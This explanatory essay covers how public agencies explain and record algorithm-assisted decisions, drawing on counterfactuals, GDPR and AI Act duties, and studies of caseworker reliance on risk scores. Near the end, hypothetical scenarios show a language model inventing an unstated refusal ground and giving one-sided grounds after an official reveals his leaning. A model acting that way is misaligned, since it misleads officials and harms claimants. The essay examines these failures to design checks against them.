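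> We have refused your application of 3 March. You must send payslips for the three months before you apply. We have yours for December and January but not for February, so we could not confirm your income. A computer model scores every application from 0 to 100, and a caseworker looks more closely at those that score 70 or more. Yours scored 80. Two facts took it over 70: your declared income is lower than the income in your tax record, and our records show two changes of address in the past year. With only one of these facts, your score would have been below 70. The caseworker saw the score before he read your file, and he made the decision. Please check that these details are correct: you declared €1,500 a month, your tax record for last year shows €1,800 a month, and you changed address on 12 June and 4 November. If any of this is wrong or out of date, tell us and we will correct it,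 run the model again and reconsider your application. You can send us the February payslip or a letter from your employer until 30 April. If it confirms the income you declared, we will grant the benefit. You can also appeal until that date, with the enclosed form or by phone. A different caseworker, who will not see the score, will decide the appeal. The advice centre on Mill Street can help you for free. A computer program drafted this letter from the caseworker's notes. J. Peeters, the caseworker, checked it and is responsible for it.

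This letter gives the reason for the closer check separately from the reason for the refusal. It states only that the caseworker saw the score first. Many offices would like to add that the score did not affect the decision, but the caseworker cannot know that.

American credit law already requires a lender that turns someone down to give the specific principal reasons. The lender may not simply say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. Lenders generally list at most four reasons, which is a sensible limit for a model with sixty inputs. Experiments with readers are needed to find out whether applicants understand these explanations.

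The longer letter adds little work. If caseworkers spend ten extra minutes on each of 300 refusals a year, the total is 50 hours. The office should also mention the score in its first request for documents, because an applicant who gives up at that point never receives a refusal letter.

### The smallest change that would have mattered

The sentence about "only one of these facts" is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of the smallest change in a person's data that would have changed the outcome. Let x be the application as it stands and f(x) its score. Let x′ be an altered version, and let d(x, x′) measure how far the alteration goes. P is the set of altered versions that the office is willing to consider. The counterfactual is then

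x* = arg min d(x, x′), over all x′ in P for which f(x′) < 70

In words, x* is the altered application closest to the real one that would not have triggered a closer check. The simplest distance is the number of facts changed. For the applicant's two facts, the model gives these scores:

| Version of the application | Facts changed | Score | Closer check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 0 | 80 | Yes |
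| Without the address change | 1 | 50 | No |
| Without the income mismatch | 1 | 40 | No |
| Without either | 2 | 30 | No |

The second and third rows tie, since either change alone is enough. Her Shapley values were 30 for the mismatch and 20 for the address change, which would have made the mismatch look like the main reason.

Counterfactuals are also easier to compute and check than Shapley values. A program can change one fact at a time, then two, and stop when the score drops below 70. With sixty yes-or-no inputs, there are 60 single changes and 1,770 pairs, which a computer can test in moments. Anyone who can run the model can confirm that the altered application scores 50, without seeing inside the model.

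But a score of 50 only means that her application would have gone through routine processing, where staff might or might not have asked for the February payslip. No program can compute what the caseworker would have done with a different file. However, the office can make a second counterfactual true by promising it. The longer letter does this by offering to grant the benefit if the payslip confirms her income.

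### Which change to tell her about

When either of two changes would have altered the decision and neither is a better explanation than the other, the office should give both. An office that gives only one can pick the one that suits it. For example, it could tell an applicant that the decision would have been different "if your declared income had matched your tax record" or "if you had not moved house". Both statements are correct, but the first puts the burden on the applicant, while the second invites the question of why the office treats moving house as suspicious. An office that wanted to avoid that question would send the first.

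The choice can also be hidden in how the office measures distance. If the office counts a change in income as twice as large as a change of address, the tie disappears and the program reports only the address. Amounts of money make this worse, because a distance that adds up raw differences treats one euro as equal to one house move. The usual remedy is to divide each input by its typical spread among applicants, but that is also a choice, and the office should record it.

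Some counterfactuals make bad advice. The model counts a mismatch when declared income differs from the tax record by more than 10%. She declared €1,500 and her tax record shows €1,800, so she would have avoided the mismatch by declaring €1,620. A program searching for the smallest change would find that €120 increase. If she really earns €1,500, the office would in effect be telling her to lie by suggesting this change.

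Other changes are impossible for her, such as undoing a move in June or changing her age. Developers often remove such facts from P, which makes sense if the explanation is meant as advice for a new application, but much less sense if she wants to contest the decision. Suppose the model used age, and the same application from a woman two years older would have scored 65. That could be the most important fact in her file, but she would never learn it from a program restricted to facts she can change. The office should run one search over the facts she can change, for advice, and another over all the facts, for her appeal.

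Advice that is correct when given can go out of date. If an applicant is told that a year at a stable address would have changed her score, the supplier may have replaced the model by the time she reapplies. An office that tells people what would have changed their score should either honour that statement for a fixed period or tell them that it describes only the current version of the model.

### When the data are wrong

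Suppose she moved only once, and a clerk entered her new address twice with different spellings. The counterfactual about her address still describes the model correctly, but she needs the office to delete the second entry, not advice about moving house.

With the record corrected, her score is 50. The correction alone does not overturn the refusal, because the February payslip is still missing. But with a score of 50, she would have gone through routine processing, and perhaps nobody would have asked for the payslip. The fairest course is for a second caseworker, who has not seen either score, to decide the application as a routine case. The office should also search for other applicants whose records list a single move twice, since the same clerk or software probably made the error more than once.

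Only the applicant is likely to notice an error in the dates she moved, so the letter has to give those dates. A phrase like "your address history" would not help her find the error. A counterfactual alone would not be enough either, because it includes only the facts in the smallest change that would have altered the decision. A wrong entry elsewhere in the file could have influenced the caseworker and still be left out.

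The letter should also state which year the tax record covers. If she has lost shifts since then, she can explain the mismatch in a sentence.

### What the European courts require

If the office is in the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives its applicants a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. Article 15 lets them ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the regulation mentions such a right only in its non-binding preamble.

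In February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on what a person must be told about an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her credit standing too low. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the credit assessment company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Providing the algorithm or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible.

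The judges added that it could be appropriate to tell the person the extent to which different data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. They suggested it as one way to meet the duty but did not require it.

They also said that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. National law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. In Eric Loomis's case, Wisconsin judges accepted that the weights behind his risk score would stay secret. He would have been better off under this procedure because a judge would have seen the weights, even though he might not have.

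A legal right to an explanation can be slow to produce one. The Austrian customer had already won a final judgment against the company, but the court that had to enforce it still needed to ask what the company must do in practice. The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale have argued that a right to an explanation is probably not the remedy most people want, since someone harmed by a decision wants action. The welfare applicant would no doubt want the second address deleted, but she can hardly get that done if nobody tells her it is there.

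### How a caseworker can cost an applicant her rights

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a caseworker makes the decision, the office can argue that the article does not apply and that the applicant has no claim to information about the system's logic. A public body could therefore avoid the duty to give this information by having someone sign each refusal, even if that person never disagrees with the system's score.

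The court narrowed this loophole in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The applicant therefore keeps their rights against the agency even if a lender's staff make the final decision.

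It is unclear how much this helps the welfare applicant. A benefit is not a contract, and the office's lawyers would say that its caseworkers plainly think for themselves, since they refuse only 300 of the 1,000 applications that the model flags. Her lawyer could answer that ordering a closer check is itself a decision, and that no human makes it because every application with 70 points or more gets one. The office would reply that a check alone does not affect her significantly. That is reasonable if the check takes two days, but much weaker if it delays her rent money by two months.

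The outcome may depend on how much the caseworkers rely on the score. The applicant cannot observe this reliance, and the office may never have measured it. Some newer or national rules avoid the problem by covering advice as well as automated decisions.

| Rule | Does it cover decisions that an official makes? | What the person can learn |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Only if the decision still counts as automated | How the organisation used her data to reach the result |
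| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, if the official relies on the output of a high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 | Yes, for public bodies | How much the algorithm contributed, the data and their source, and the parameters and, where appropriate, weights applied to her case |
| Australia's new privacy duty | Yes, if a program makes or informs the decision | A general description in the organisation's privacy policy |

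The French rule would serve the applicant best, though it has exceptions such as national security. She could ask how much the score contributed to the decision and, in some cases, for the weights, which the office leaves out of its register entry. In Australia, organisations must cover in their privacy policies any computer program that makes or informs decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or interests, according to *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026) from the OAIC, the country's privacy regulator. An applicant could learn from such a policy that the office scores applications, but not why it refused hers, because the policy is the same for everyone.

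### Whether Article 86 applies yet

Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that used the system (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right, so it will mainly be used for decisions in which an official took part.

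The AI Act's right to an explanation covers most of the systems that Annex III lists as high-risk. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* includes access to essential services among the fields on that list, and a welfare model falls under that field. But if a welfare office switched to logistic regression, which the European Commission does not count as AI, its applicants could lose this right. The GDPR avoids this gap because it covers automated processing of any kind.

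The start date is hard to state. The AI Act began to apply generally on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, kept that date but postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. It moved them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list, on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

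Article 86 was not postponed, so it has formally applied since August 2026. However, the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones nearly all of the section that classifies systems as high-risk. The applicant's lawyer could argue that Annex III already exists and clearly lists the welfare model. The office's lawyer could answer that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Article 113 does not settle who is right, so a cautious office would answer the request.

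Older systems may have even longer to comply. The AI Act gives high-risk systems already in service a grace period, as long as their design does not change significantly, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) appears to give August 2030 as the deadline for those meant for public authorities. The welfare office has used its model since March 2025, so it could try to rely on the grace period. The GDPR might also change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that proposed amendments to it were still under negotiation when the AI Act changes took effect.

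### A program that checks notices against the law

Even where the law clearly requires reasons, somebody has to check that they are legally sound, and few offices could have a lawyer read every letter. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) presents a program designed to do part of this checking for CalFresh, California's food assistance scheme. CalFresh's county offices must send a written notice explaining each approval, refusal, cut or termination.

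The program first builds a fixed vocabulary from the CalFresh regulations, with terms such as gross income and household size. A language model then translates each regulation into a logical rule, for example that a household whose gross income exceeds the limit for its size is not eligible, and the program stores the rule with its paragraph number. Next, the language model translates the reasoning in a notice into the same form, and the program adds the facts of the case. Finally, a solver, software that checks whether a set of statements can all be true together, looks for a contradiction. If it finds one, it returns a small set of rules that contradict the notice.

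In one case, a county ended a San Diego man's benefits because his income was over the limit for one person. He received $2,678.41 a month, made up of $728.11 in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit, and the limit used in the test was $2,082. The solver found no contradiction. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the same explanation, the solver found a contradiction and identified the correct paragraph on income limits.

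They tested the program in the same way on 50 cases reconstructed from published appeal decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. Each case appeared once as it was and once with the outcome reversed. The program distinguished sound from faulty versions with 97.7% accuracy and made mistakes only in the student cases.

The program was less good at identifying which rule a faulty notice broke. The researchers measured this with an F1 score, which is 1 when a program lists every relevant rule and no others. Scores ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. The researchers report that the right rule was consistently among those listed, so the low scores must come mostly from extra rules. If so, about two of every three rules listed for income were wrong. A lawyer could still use such a list to decide where to look, but an applicant would have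 trouble with it.

The 97.7% is less impressive than it looks, because every faulty notice in the test was made by reversing the outcome. A county is unlikely to tell someone that it has approved his benefits because his income is too high. Real notices contain less obvious errors, such as applying last year's limit, leaving out an exemption or giving a reason too vague to test, and the experiment included none of these. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that they used controlled cases and that rules in this form cannot capture the parts of welfare law that require judgement.

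The San Diego case also shows how little a legally sound notice may tell its reader. The notice passed the check, but the text the researchers quote gives neither the amounts nor the kinds of income the county had counted. At his hearing, the man did not dispute the amounts. He said someone had told him that his unemployment benefit would not count as income. A line listing the two sums would have shown him what to argue about.

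A program like this would be most useful before the letters go out, to catch obvious contradictions. The welfare office could also add checks that need no logic solver, such as whether each letter contains a deadline, the facts used and a named caseworker. But a letter can pass all of these checks and still give a reason that the caseworker never had in mind.

### Letters that a language model drafts

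The risk that a letter misstates the reasons for a decision grows when a language model writes it. Suppose the caseworker's notes read "Feb payslip missing. Two addresses?? Rang, no answer." The model might turn them into a polite paragraph refusing the application for insufficient evidence of income and residence, despite the office's attempts to contact the applicant. The caseworker had only wondered about the addresses, but he skims the draft, notices nothing wrong, and signs it. The applicant then spends a month collecting proof of where she lives, although she only needed to send the missing payslip.

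Thinner notes could make the result worse. If the caseworker writes only "refuse, docs", the model has to supply the ground for refusal, and it will tend to use the one that usually appears in such letters. That ground is plausible because it is common, so nothing would prompt his manager, or a program that compares letters with the law, to flag it.

Defenders of these tools reply that officials also paste in standard paragraphs and often settle on their reasons after deciding. This reply is largely right, since even if language models were banned, caseworkers writing their own letters could not report how much the score influenced them.

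Writing the reasons for a decision can also help the caseworker. If he cannot finish the sentence "I am refusing this because", he may go back to the file. He loses that prompt if a model gives him a finished paragraph. On appeal, the applicant's adviser can ask the caseworker what he meant by a phrase he wrote, but if the model wrote it, the caseworker can only interpret it. An office that keeps its caseworkers' notes could investigate how often this matters in practice.

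The office can reduce the risk by having the caseworker select the legal ground, and the document or missing document that supports it, before the model drafts the letter. The model then uses only those entries. A colleague compares a sample of letters with the entries, sentence by sentence. This is much simpler than testing whether a model's account of its own reasoning is faithful, because the colleague can read both texts.

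Before using the model, the office can test it by deleting the ground for refusal from 50 sets of old case notes and having it draft a letter from each. A safe tool would flag the missing ground. If the model supplies a ground in even five of the 50 letters, the office should use the caseworker's own words for the paragraph that gives the reasons and let the model draft only the rest.

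## Recording what the official did with the machine's advice

A colleague can check a drafted letter against the caseworker's notes, but cannot tell from the letter, the notes or the model's documentation how much the model's score influenced the caseworker. An auditor who finds 100 mistaken refusals cannot tell from these records whether the caseworkers believed bad scores or would have made the same mistakes without any score.

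Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had a gap of this kind even before it had a model. According to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), the county expected its hotline staff to look up a family's history before deciding whether to investigate a report of neglect, but had no way to confirm that they did.

A public body needs a decision record that stores evidence of what the system showed the official, what the official did, and why.

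### What the record contains

Abbasi and colleagues suggest a contract clause requiring the software to log both its recommendation and the final decision. This is a sensible minimum, but a reviewer also needs to know what happened between the two. Suppose the welfare office changes its procedure so that the caseworker reads the file and estimates how likely an overpayment is, on the model's scale of 0 to 100, before he sees the score. The record for the refused applicant might look like this.

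| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| First view, before the score | 10:07. Estimate: 40. "Ask for February payslip." |
| What the screen showed | 10:08. Score 80, model version 2.3. Two facts listed: income mismatch, address change. |
| Time and steps | Opened the file at 10:01. Phoned the applicant at 10:12, no answer. Decided at 10:19. |
| Final decision | Refuse. Estimate: 70. |
| Reason for following or overriding the advice | February payslip missing, so income not confirmed |
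| Supervisor's change | None. Approved at 15:30. |

The software should save the screen as the caseworker saw it, because running the model again later may produce a different score. In Allegheny, a fault gave staff some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the scores displayed to staff, because the researchers could not have recreated the fault afterwards.

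The record should also include any explanation the official saw on the screen. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with 156 counsellors at an employment service in the European Union. All of them saw a risk assessment and could keep or replace it, and 79 also saw a list of six inputs picked out by the explanation method SHAP. Counsellors made worse decisions when the list included an input whose effect contradicted what they already believed.

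The software should fill in as many fields as it can, since people forget to. In *Better Together?*, a study of a child protection trial in Colorado, Grimon and Mills (2025) found that the notes recorded the algorithm's score in at least 73% of the cases where a team could see one. They think teams looked at the score more often than that but sometimes left it out of the notes.

The final decision also needs its own field. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, studied the Swedish Public Employment Service, whose data had no single field for what the caseworker decided. Rambjer had to infer the decision from other entries, such as whether the jobseeker started a support programme within three months. Caseworkers could also correct a jobseeker's data and rerun the algorithm, and a good record would then keep both results.

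A supervisor's change needs a separate entry because otherwise the caseworker may get the blame or credit for it. If an official consulted a chatbot, the record should also include the prompts and answers.

### Asking for a first judgement

If an official does not record a judgement before seeing the machine's advice, a reviewer can see that the official agreed with the advice but not whether it changed the decision. Some agencies could easily add this step. Allegheny's screeners already review the allegations and the family's history before they run the tool, and the Colorado teams read the caller's account aloud before they look up the score. They would only have to write down a provisional decision at that point.

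If this takes three minutes per file, the welfare office would spend 50 hours a year on its 1,000 flagged applications. The office can manage that, but a child protection team with only minutes for each family may not have the time. Writing down a first view could also lead an official to defend it even when the score is right.

Caseworkers at the welfare office receive only applications that scored 70 or more, so they know something about the score before they open a file. To get a first view that the score hasn't influenced, the office could add the 200 unflagged applications it checks each quarter to the same queue. Caseworkers would then receive 800 unflagged and 1,000 flagged files a year, and could infer little about a file's score from its being in the queue.

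A reasonable compromise is to ask caseworkers for a first judgement on a random fifth of the flagged files, which would take ten hours a year. This is enough to estimate how much the score influences caseworkers in general, though most refused applicants' records would not include a first judgement. Where a decision could put someone in prison or take a child from its parents, three minutes per file is little time to spend, and the agency should ask for a first judgement every time it safely can.

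### Weight of advice

With both estimates on record, the office can calculate how far the caseworker moved towards the score:

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

In the example, the official started at 40, saw a score of 80 and ended at 70, so the weight of advice is (70 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40) = 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75, meaning he moved three quarters of the way to the score. The weight would be 0 if he had stayed at 40 and 1 if he had adopted the score. It would be negative if he had moved away from the score and above 1 if he had overshot it.

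The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero, and it is unreliable when the two are close. A caseworker who starts at 78, sees 80 and ends at 82 has a weight of advice of 2, although he changed his estimate by only four points. An office could leave out cases where the first estimate and the advice differ by less than ten points, and report how many it left out.

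Different behavior can produce the same average. If half the caseworkers ignore the score and half copy it, the average is 0.5, the same as if everyone moved halfway toward it. For yes-or-no decisions, the office can instead count how often officials switch to the advised decision. If their first decision differed from the advice in 60 cases and they changed it in 45, they switched 75% of the time.

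A high weight of advice doesn't mean that the caseworker relied too much on the score. Moving from 40 to 70 made his estimate more accurate if the application contained an overpayment, and less accurate if it didn't. He might also have changed his estimate because he read the file a second time. The office can check for this by asking caseworkers to estimate some files twice without showing them a score.

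### When 920 of 1,000 flags are confirmed

Most agencies have no record of officials' first judgements, but they can still test whether their human review is more than a formality. Suppose a housing benefit office uses a model that flags 1,000 claims for suspension. Payments stop only if a caseworker confirms the flag, and caseworkers confirm 920.

An 8% override rate alone doesn't show that caseworkers are rubber-stamping the flags. If 920 of the 1,000 flags are correct, careful caseworkers would also override about 8%. The office therefore draws 100 of the 1,000 flagged claims at random and gives them to colleagues who do not see the score or the first caseworker's decision. It mixes in some unflagged claims so that the colleagues don't assume every claim was flagged. They would suspend 70 of the 100 flagged claims.

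A sample of 100 has a margin of error, which for a 95% confidence interval is

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.09

or about nine percentage points. If colleagues reviewed all 1,000 claims in this way, they would probably confirm between 61% and 79%. The gap from the original 92% is 22 points, and even at the edge of the margin it is 13 points, too large to be an accident of which claims the office drew.

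The office can conclude that people who see the flag confirm more suspensions than people who review the same kind of claim without it, but not that 220 suspensions were wrong. The model may detect real problems that the colleagues missed, and only a full investigation of the disputed claims would establish which suspensions were justified.

Something other than the score may explain the gap. The colleagues may have had half an hour per claim when the first caseworkers had five minutes, or they may have been more careful because they knew someone would study their answers. The office can test this by giving another 100 randomly chosen claims to colleagues who work under these same conditions but do see the score. If they confirm about 90, the score probably explains most of the gap. If they confirm about 70, the office should look at its caseworkers' workload first.

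### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Real agencies seldom run such tests, but the fault in Allegheny County created something similar by accident. Since August 2016, the county's hotline staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. It uses county records to produce a score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home is 18 or more, the software labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and staff need a supervisor's approval if they decide not to investigate.

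De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Staff investigated about 45% of reports in both periods, but the kinds of reports they chose changed. They investigated 71% of the cases the model placed in the mandatory group, up from 58% before the tool was introduced. The tool clearly influenced staff, though they still rejected its strongest recommendation fairly often.

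The fault made the software read some items in a family's records as zero, so some scores were too low and others too high, usually only slightly. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but only about 30% of the rest. After visiting, investigators accepted more than half of the first group for services and only 15% of the others. This is good evidence that staff used what they heard on the phone and read in the records to make up for scores that were too low.

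Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases that carried the mandatory label by mistake, only somewhat less often than the 66% for all cases with that label. The call itself may have justified some of the investigations of wrongly labelled families. If staff had recorded a first judgement, the researchers could have separated those investigations from the ones that the label caused.

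Screeners could have produced these results without suspecting any error in the software, by giving the score some weight and the call a lot.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still see the underlying records and had learned the job before the tool arrived. The second advantage disappears as those staff retire. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a child abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool existed. An agency that tests its staff only once, soon after launch, may overestimate how well its staff will use the tool ten years later.

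### Whether overriding helps

Research on race in Allegheny shows how much people's judgement of overrides depends on what they compare them with. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, compared the workers' decisions with what the tool would have done alone, and found that the workers narrowed the gap between Black and white children. GroupLens' 2022 summary of the research, published under the same title, quotes a worker who set aside an old criminal record because a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

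Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions made with the tool to those made before it existed. Staff had been 11 percentage points more likely to investigate reports about Black children than about white children, and the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. The two findings are compatible, because staff using the tool may make less unequal decisions than the tool would alone, and less unequal decisions than staff made without it.

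The Colorado trial gives stronger evidence because it randomly selected which families' scores the teams could see. Grimon and Mills followed 4,681 children and found 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries among those whose scores were visible. A broader index of harm was also lower, though the difference was barely statistically significant. Yet seeing the scores did not lead the teams to investigate more families overall, or more of those with high scores. An auditor who measured only how closely decisions followed the scores would have concluded that the tool made no difference. The teams' written notes suggest that the tool freed them to think about matters the model did not cover well, such as recent changes in the family.

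A tool's influence can also fade. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines a western US county where the software could display scores in morning meetings but not afternoon ones. Across about 130,000 observations, access to the score led teams to investigate somewhat fewer low-risk reports but had no such effect on higher-risk reports, and the effects weakened over time. Vaithianathan helped develop the Colorado tool and co-wrote the study of racial gaps in Allegheny, so replications by people without a stake in these tools would be valuable.

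At Sweden's employment service, overriding the algorithm seems to have done slight harm. The algorithm recommended either independent job search or a support programme, and the booking system assigned jobseekers to caseworkers more or less at random. Rambjer could therefore compare 892 caseworkers across 130,705 decisions in 2022. On average, they departed from the recommendation in 13.5% of cases. Departing at this rate, rather than never, lowered the share of jobseekers in full-time work after six months by an estimated 1.4 percentage points. After twelve months the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

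The Swedish caseworkers may have had aims other than quick employment, such as spreading programme places more evenly between groups. In Flanders, counsellors did appear to have valuable private information about jobseekers, according to *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling* (Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2024). An agency cannot take a good override rate from another country, so it has to compare its own overrides with what happened to people afterwards.

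### A tool that staff rarely used and wanted to keep

Several employment services have tools like the Swedish one. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) describes Portugal's, which rates people's risk of staying unemployed as low, medium or high. A counsellor then decides whether to offer, for example, retraining. In *Algorithmic Long-Term Unemployment Risk Assessment in Use*, Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2020) studied counsellors who used such a tool and found that its promised benefits were hard to achieve in a public agency.

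Data Responsibly's *Principles for Making Transparent Algorithmic Systems* describes a case in which employment service staff said they rarely used the tool's output or its explanations but preferred to keep the tool. They had more confidence in their own decisions and liked having a "potential backup". The guide calls this the performance-use paradox.

"Backup" could mean a second opinion in a doubtful case or protection if a decision turns out badly. A decision record would help tell these apart. A counsellor who wants a second opinion opens the score before deciding, while one who wants protection can decide first, look afterwards, and mention the score only if it agrees. The file would then list the score as a reason, although the score had no effect on the decision.

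Staff may also understate the tool's influence. They reported rarely using it, but a counsellor who glances at the words "high risk" may be influenced without thinking of that as use.

### Reasons composed to fit the score

People's reports of their own reasons are unreliable, including what they write in the reason field of a decision record. The welfare caseworker wrote that the February payslip was missing, but it was already missing at 10:07, when he planned to ask for it. By 10:19 he had refused, after seeing a score of 80 and phoning without getting an answer. The unanswered call alone might have changed his mind, or the score might have, and he may not know which did. If he felt sure of the refusal before he had a reason for it, the missing payslip was an easy reason to write down.

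The timestamps are still very useful to the applicant. Her lawyer can see that the caseworker changed his mind after the score appeared and ask him about it, which would be impossible if the record contained only the reason.

The office can test caseworkers' reasons by comparing many cases. Suppose caseworkers refuse 60 of 100 flagged applications that are missing one payslip. Of 100 unflagged applications with the same gap, they refuse only 15 and ask the other 85 applicants for the document. The missing payslip then can't be the whole reason for the refusals. The flagged applications may have had other problems, so a stricter test would take files from closed cases and show some caseworkers a score of 30 and others a score of 80 for the same file. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) used a similar design in college admissions, varying which of two equally defensible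 algorithmic inputs a reviewer saw for the same application.

Written reasons carry some information. Swedish caseworkers had to give one when they rejected a recommendation of job search assistance. When they wrote that a jobseeker was likely to find work anyway and assigned independent search, about 62% of those jobseekers were in work within six months, compared with the 56% Rambjer would expect from choosing people at random. Only 47 caseworkers gave this reason, and the comparison group was not a perfect match. Even a caseworker who predicted correctly could have overridden the advice for another reason, for example because the jobseeker didn't want to take part.

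This kind of test cannot establish why a caseworker refused a particular applicant. The office can reduce the problem by having him enter a provisional reason before he sees the score, but anything he adds afterwards remains open to doubt.

### When records become staff surveillance

A record that times each step and counts each override also lets managers monitor caseworkers. A manager could rank them by speed or by how often they override the score. To protect themselves, caseworkers might override it less often and paste the same careful sentence into every file. The record would then look complete but contain less and less of their reasoning.

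Some evidence supports the worry that discretion moves out of sight. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites fieldwork by Brayne and Christin in a police department and a criminal court, where staff resisted algorithmic tools. Where the tools took hold, discretion tended to move to less visible parts of the organisation. A caseworker who dislikes the record could similarly settle a case with a colleague in the corridor and enter the first judgement afterwards. Brayne and Christin studied the tools rather than decision records, so their findings make this outcome plausible but do not prove it.

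Part of the problem is that some agencies ask officials for reasons only when they disagree with the machine's advice. In Sweden, some departures from the advice needed a written reason or a committee's approval, and in Allegheny, staff need a supervisor's approval to reject the strongest recommendation. If disagreeing takes ten extra minutes, tired officials will agree more. An agency can correct this by requiring a short reason either way, or by asking for reasons in a random sample of agreements.

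The agency can also limit who sees the records. Managers need override rates and review times for the whole office, with names removed. An individual record should be open to the affected person, subject to other people's privacy, and to an appeal body, a court or an investigator handling a specific complaint. The rules should bar the use of individual records for speed targets or pay, and staff representatives should help write them. The rules belong in a binding agreement, because staff will have reason to doubt them if a new manager can change them.

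For every case, the office needs a record of what the screen showed, the decision, the reason and any change a supervisor made, because any applicant may appeal. It needs detailed timings only for a sample of cases. Timings are a crude measure of how carefully an official read a file, since the file may have been left open over lunch.

Records can protect staff as well. If the office blames a caseworker for a wrongful refusal, he can use them to show that the score was wrong, that a supervisor overruled him, or that he had forty files to finish that day.

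## Checking the reasoning of language models

A decision record is fairly simple when the machine's advice is a single score. An official who consults a language model gets pages of text instead, and the advice depends partly on what they type.

### A decision reached in conversation

Suppose an official at a disability benefits office has to decide whether a claimant is unable to walk 200 metres, the legal test for a mobility payment. The claimant's file is 140 pages long, so the official asks a language model for a summary. The summary quotes a doctor's letter saying that she can walk 200 metres on a good day, but leaves out a physiotherapist's report that she has two good days a week. He asks whether she meets the test and reads that the evidence is mixed. He then types that he is inclined to refuse the claim and asks for the strongest grounds, which the model turns into a draft decision.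 He deletes one paragraph, changes "may be able to walk" to "can walk", and signs.

The reasons for this refusal are spread across several messages. The summary left out the most important report. When the official mentioned which way he was leaning, the model gave him grounds for only one side, and his edit made the draft sound more certain than the evidence justified. A colleague who read only the signed decision, which quotes the doctor's letter accurately, would find nothing wrong.

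A language model generates each reply from the conversation so far, so the remark about refusing could have influenced everything after it. To reconstruct the decision, a reviewer needs to see the whole exchange and know the conditions in which it took place.

| What to keep | In this case | What it lets a reviewer find out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, including standing instructions that the office or supplier adds to every conversation | "I am inclined to refuse" | Whether the official steered the model |
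| Model and version | The exact version, not just the product's name | Whether the office's tests apply to this model |
| Settings | How much reasoning the model could do, how much randomness, which tools | Whether a second run is comparable |
| Documents | The file, and the passages that the software passed to the model | Whether the physiotherapist's report ever reached the model |
| Outputs | The summary, every answer and draft, any visible reasoning | What the official could have read |
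| Human edits | The deleted paragraph, "may be able to" changed to "can" | Who chose the final words |

Many tools search a long file and give the model only the passages that seem relevant. Offices can easily overlook these passages when they check the model's reasoning. If the model's output omits a physiotherapist's report because the search missed it, the office has to repair the search, but a better search would not help if the model received the report and left it out.

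The office must also store the outputs, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and a second run may differ. If the office repeats the conversation ten times and gets a recommendation to refuse seven times, it learns how stable the advice is, but not which advice the official read.

### Chat logs as public records

Public bodies may already have to hand over officials' conversations with language models. In March 2025 *New Scientist* reported that it had used a freedom of information request to obtain ChatGPT exchanges by Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "antimatter" and "digital inclusion" meant. His department first refused to release his chat history because it mixed personal and official use, but released the official part after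 the magazine narrowed its request.

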